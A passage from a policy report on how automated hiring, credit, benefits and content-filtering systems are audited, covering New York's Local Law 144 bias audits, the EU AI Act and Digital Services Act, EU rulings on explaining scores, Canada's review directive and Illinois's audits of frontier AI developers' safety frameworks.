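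An employer knows whom it rejected but never learns how well they would have done the job, a problem known as selective labels. The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require this missing information. Without it, however, the ratio can't show whether a rejection was wrongful.

The audit can also miss differences between groups. Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

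Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised the median test for this reason in their paper *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect. They found that the test could underestimate bias, both in invented examples and in data from a real recruitment tool. They also thought the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules was unreliable.

The audits do not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. They can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. A fair filter would not correct for a recruiter's advertisement that reached few women.

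### Missing information about applicants

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The auditor lacked this information for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *n* who applied, and another *x* applicants did not say which group they belonged to, the group's true selection rate is between

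*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*),

assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/130 to 75/130, and the ratio anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15.

When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

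Employers know how many of the unknown applicants advanced, so they could narrow the range without collecting more data. If 15 of the 30 advanced, the ratio in the example would be between 0.78 and 1.04, with the men's rate held fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish the number of unknown applicants who advanced.

An employer's audit may also contain little or no data from that employer, because the rules let auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool, even though they may set different pass marks. A reader usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

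### How many employers comply

Nobody knows how many employers had to publish an audit, so the number that broke the law can't be calculated. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report may have broken the law, had no automated tool, or decided that its tool was not covered. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

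Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law's scope.

Some employers also seem to have stopped auditing their tools after the first audit. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces the rule that an employer may not keep using a tool once its last audit is more than a year old. Yet the researchers found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, or they may have posted new reports that the researchers couldn't find.

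Employers have a reason not to publish their impact ratios. A low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which Wright and colleagues note can cost much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and an employer risks it only if someone complains.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

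In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same material. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to explain as ordinary disagreement. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise it lacked.

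DCWP also relied on complaints, but many could not reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% were misrouted. Even a helpline that routed every call correctly would have had limited value, because rejected applicants often can't tell that software was involved.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to send complaints to the right staff, train those staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings in August 2026 as a sign of where regulation of hiring tools was heading.

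The audit is a good example of one outside reviewer checking another. The Comptroller checked whether DCWP enforced the law, and DCWP was supposed to check whether employers followed it, but neither had to find out whether the filters turned away people who should have had an interview.

### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when an organisation uses an audit to appear more trustworthy than the audit justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found several possible examples in New York. One software company said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free from "any biases", but the public version did not show how many applicants were in each group. Another audit put green labels on every result but had used only test data rather than data from real hiring.

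The rules allow test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants were invented and their scores came from a random number generator. If scores are random, about half of each group will be above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

An auditor can also produce a flattering result from real data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the rules specify so little about sampling that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Another described a client who had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

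Defenders of the law accept many of these criticisms. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes later ones better. Others said that audits had led companies to document their systems, improve how they handled data and let more staff discuss how the company used AI. Published figures might also help applicants or regulators bring a case. Another auditor doubted this because applicants would find it very hard to prove discrimination.

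The published results give the law's defenders some support. In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. If employers had used the law only to praise themselves, we would expect few such results. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or 2.3%, but they were counting ratios rather than audits, so the two findings are closer than they look. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were unrelated, an audit with 30 ratios would still have about a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

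Groves and colleagues point out that the law does not require an employer to repair or stop using a tool with a low ratio. Some auditors want more than the required arithmetic. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discrimination. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe problems with data reliability and demographic coverage that they ran into while building software for the audits.

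A better version of the law would keep the duty to publish and also require employers to register every screening tool, use their actual pass marks in the calculation, and examine a sample of rejected applicants. The last change would cost the most, but it is the only one that could show whether a tool rejects good candidates.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a fuller assessment of whether a rule is adequate than New York's law does, but the company that made the system usually does the assessment itself. The Act classes many gatekeeping systems as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, scores people's creditworthiness or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Before selling or using such a system, its provider must show that the system manages risks, uses suitable data, keeps records, allows human oversight and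 is accurate enough for its purpose.

Under Article 43, providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documents, confirms that they meet the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. No outsider has to take part. The seller of the benefits agency's matching software could therefore certify it, or the agency could if it built the software itself.

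Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, face a stricter procedure. The provider must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards, in which case it may choose internal control. A notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's inadequate. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's approval process.

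The EU limited outside assessment because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other risks that AI creates. This was a fair concern, since a certificate from an incompetent assessor can be worse than none. The Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and benefits systems later. Until then, national authorities can inspect a provider's documents and data, and in some cases its source code, after the system is on sale, but they don't have to inspect every system.

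Some gatekeeping rules fall outside the high-risk requirements. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a fixed instruction to close any claim with a mismatched surname could be exempt. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, although it must document its reasons. This is risky for gatekeeping rules because a step classed as preparatory can decide the outcome.

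None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for hiring, credit, benefits and biometric systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

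Platforms also have admission rules, such as filters that remove posts before anyone sees them. These filters resemble the benefits agency's software because usually nobody checks whether a removed post should have stayed up. The Act requires platforms to assess serious risks from such systems, including risks to freedom of expression, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. To judge whether a measure is effective, an auditor has to consider whether the platform's rule is adequate, not just whether the platform followed it.

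The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report, but it can remove confidential information.

The main weakness is that the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The polluting plants in Gujarat did the same, with poor results. Platform audits might do better because the European Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But "effective" is a vague standard, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to interpret it generously.

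### What a person can learn about a score

European data protection law instead gives rights to the person affected. In the SCHUFA case (2023), described at the start of this report, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. EU law generally prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that produces such scores must therefore meet one of these exceptions, even if the lender makes the final choice.

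The Court also noted that a law authorising such decisions must include safeguards, among them appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors. This gives a regulator some basis for questioning whether a scoring rule is good enough, but it does not require anyone to check the rule regularly.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after a company's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The widow in the earlier example would have learned from such an explanation that her surname was the problem.

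The company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This is close to the confidential access an auditor needs.

But each explanation covers only one person's data. Even if a thousand rejected customers each received an accurate explanation, none would learn how many of them would have paid their bills. An explanation also helps only people who know they can ask for one.

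### Peer review in Canada

Canada's federal government requires expert review of its own systems, except those at the lowest impact level. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department first completes the impact questionnaire described earlier, which places the system at one of four levels. At the two middle levels, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at the highest level at least two. Instead of consulting experts, it may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

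The expert can come from another public body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a private contractor. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the subject. An expert may question the rule itself as well as its software. For example, a reviewer of the benefits agency's system could ask why a different surname should close a claim.

The directive has several weaknesses, however. The department chooses the expert and can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review, so the expert may not control how the public learns about a serious criticism. The directive also sets no pass mark, such as a limit on wrongful rejections. And a review before launch can't include a sample of the claims the system later closes. HMRC's child benefit scheme, which changed after its pilot, shows that an early review can quickly become outdated.

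### AI developers' safety rules

The remaining laws and proposals deal mainly with how AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally. None deals with decisions about individuals, but the companies' decisions involve a kind of admission rule for models, so it matters whether an auditor may question the thresholds a company has set for itself.

Illinois has the first American law to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to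 Regulate Frontier AI*.

Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. The auditor checks compliance with the framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the audits as covering "safety-framework compliance", and Latham & Watkins call them compliance audits.

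Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes 50% of the tasks in a test of dangerous skills. A new model completes 45%, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor could confirm that the company ran the test properly and followed its framework. But in a compliance audit, the auditor would not have to report that 30% would have been a safer threshold. A company can also make compliance easier by weakening its framework, as the earlier assessment of developers' frameworks found.

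The Act leaves some room for a deeper review. A framework must explain how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. An outside expert hired for that purpose could criticise the 50% threshold, but the company would still decide what to ask the expert, unless the state or the auditor insisted on more.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. He may be right, but those firms would still lack the national standards TechNet was concerned about.

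TechNet's objection is stronger against an audit of whether a company's rules are adequate than against an audit of whether the company followed them. An auditor needs little subjective judgement to establish whether a company ran a test it had promised. But limiting the auditor to such questions makes the audit more reliable but less useful. It would be better for the state to publish minimum thresholds, or at least require companies to justify their own to someone who can reject the justification.

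The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, one with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Publication may therefore matter more than the fine. The public will see a redacted summary, while state officials receive the full report.

As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. Each certifier would have written its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so it could have rejected a developer's thresholds. But developers could have chosen among certifiers, which would have given each certifier a reason to be lenient. The attorney general would have had to watch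 for this and withdraw approval from any certifier that became too lenient.

Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced, would have required auditors to enrol on a state register and let members of the public report their misconduct. This could discourage careless audits, and would be useful for hiring and benefits systems too. The bill would not have set an AI company's threshold or given an auditor the right to question it.

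The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally enforceable. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might question a company's thresholds if her contract allowed it, but the company could restrict her to checking compliance, or ignore her findings, without breaking the law.
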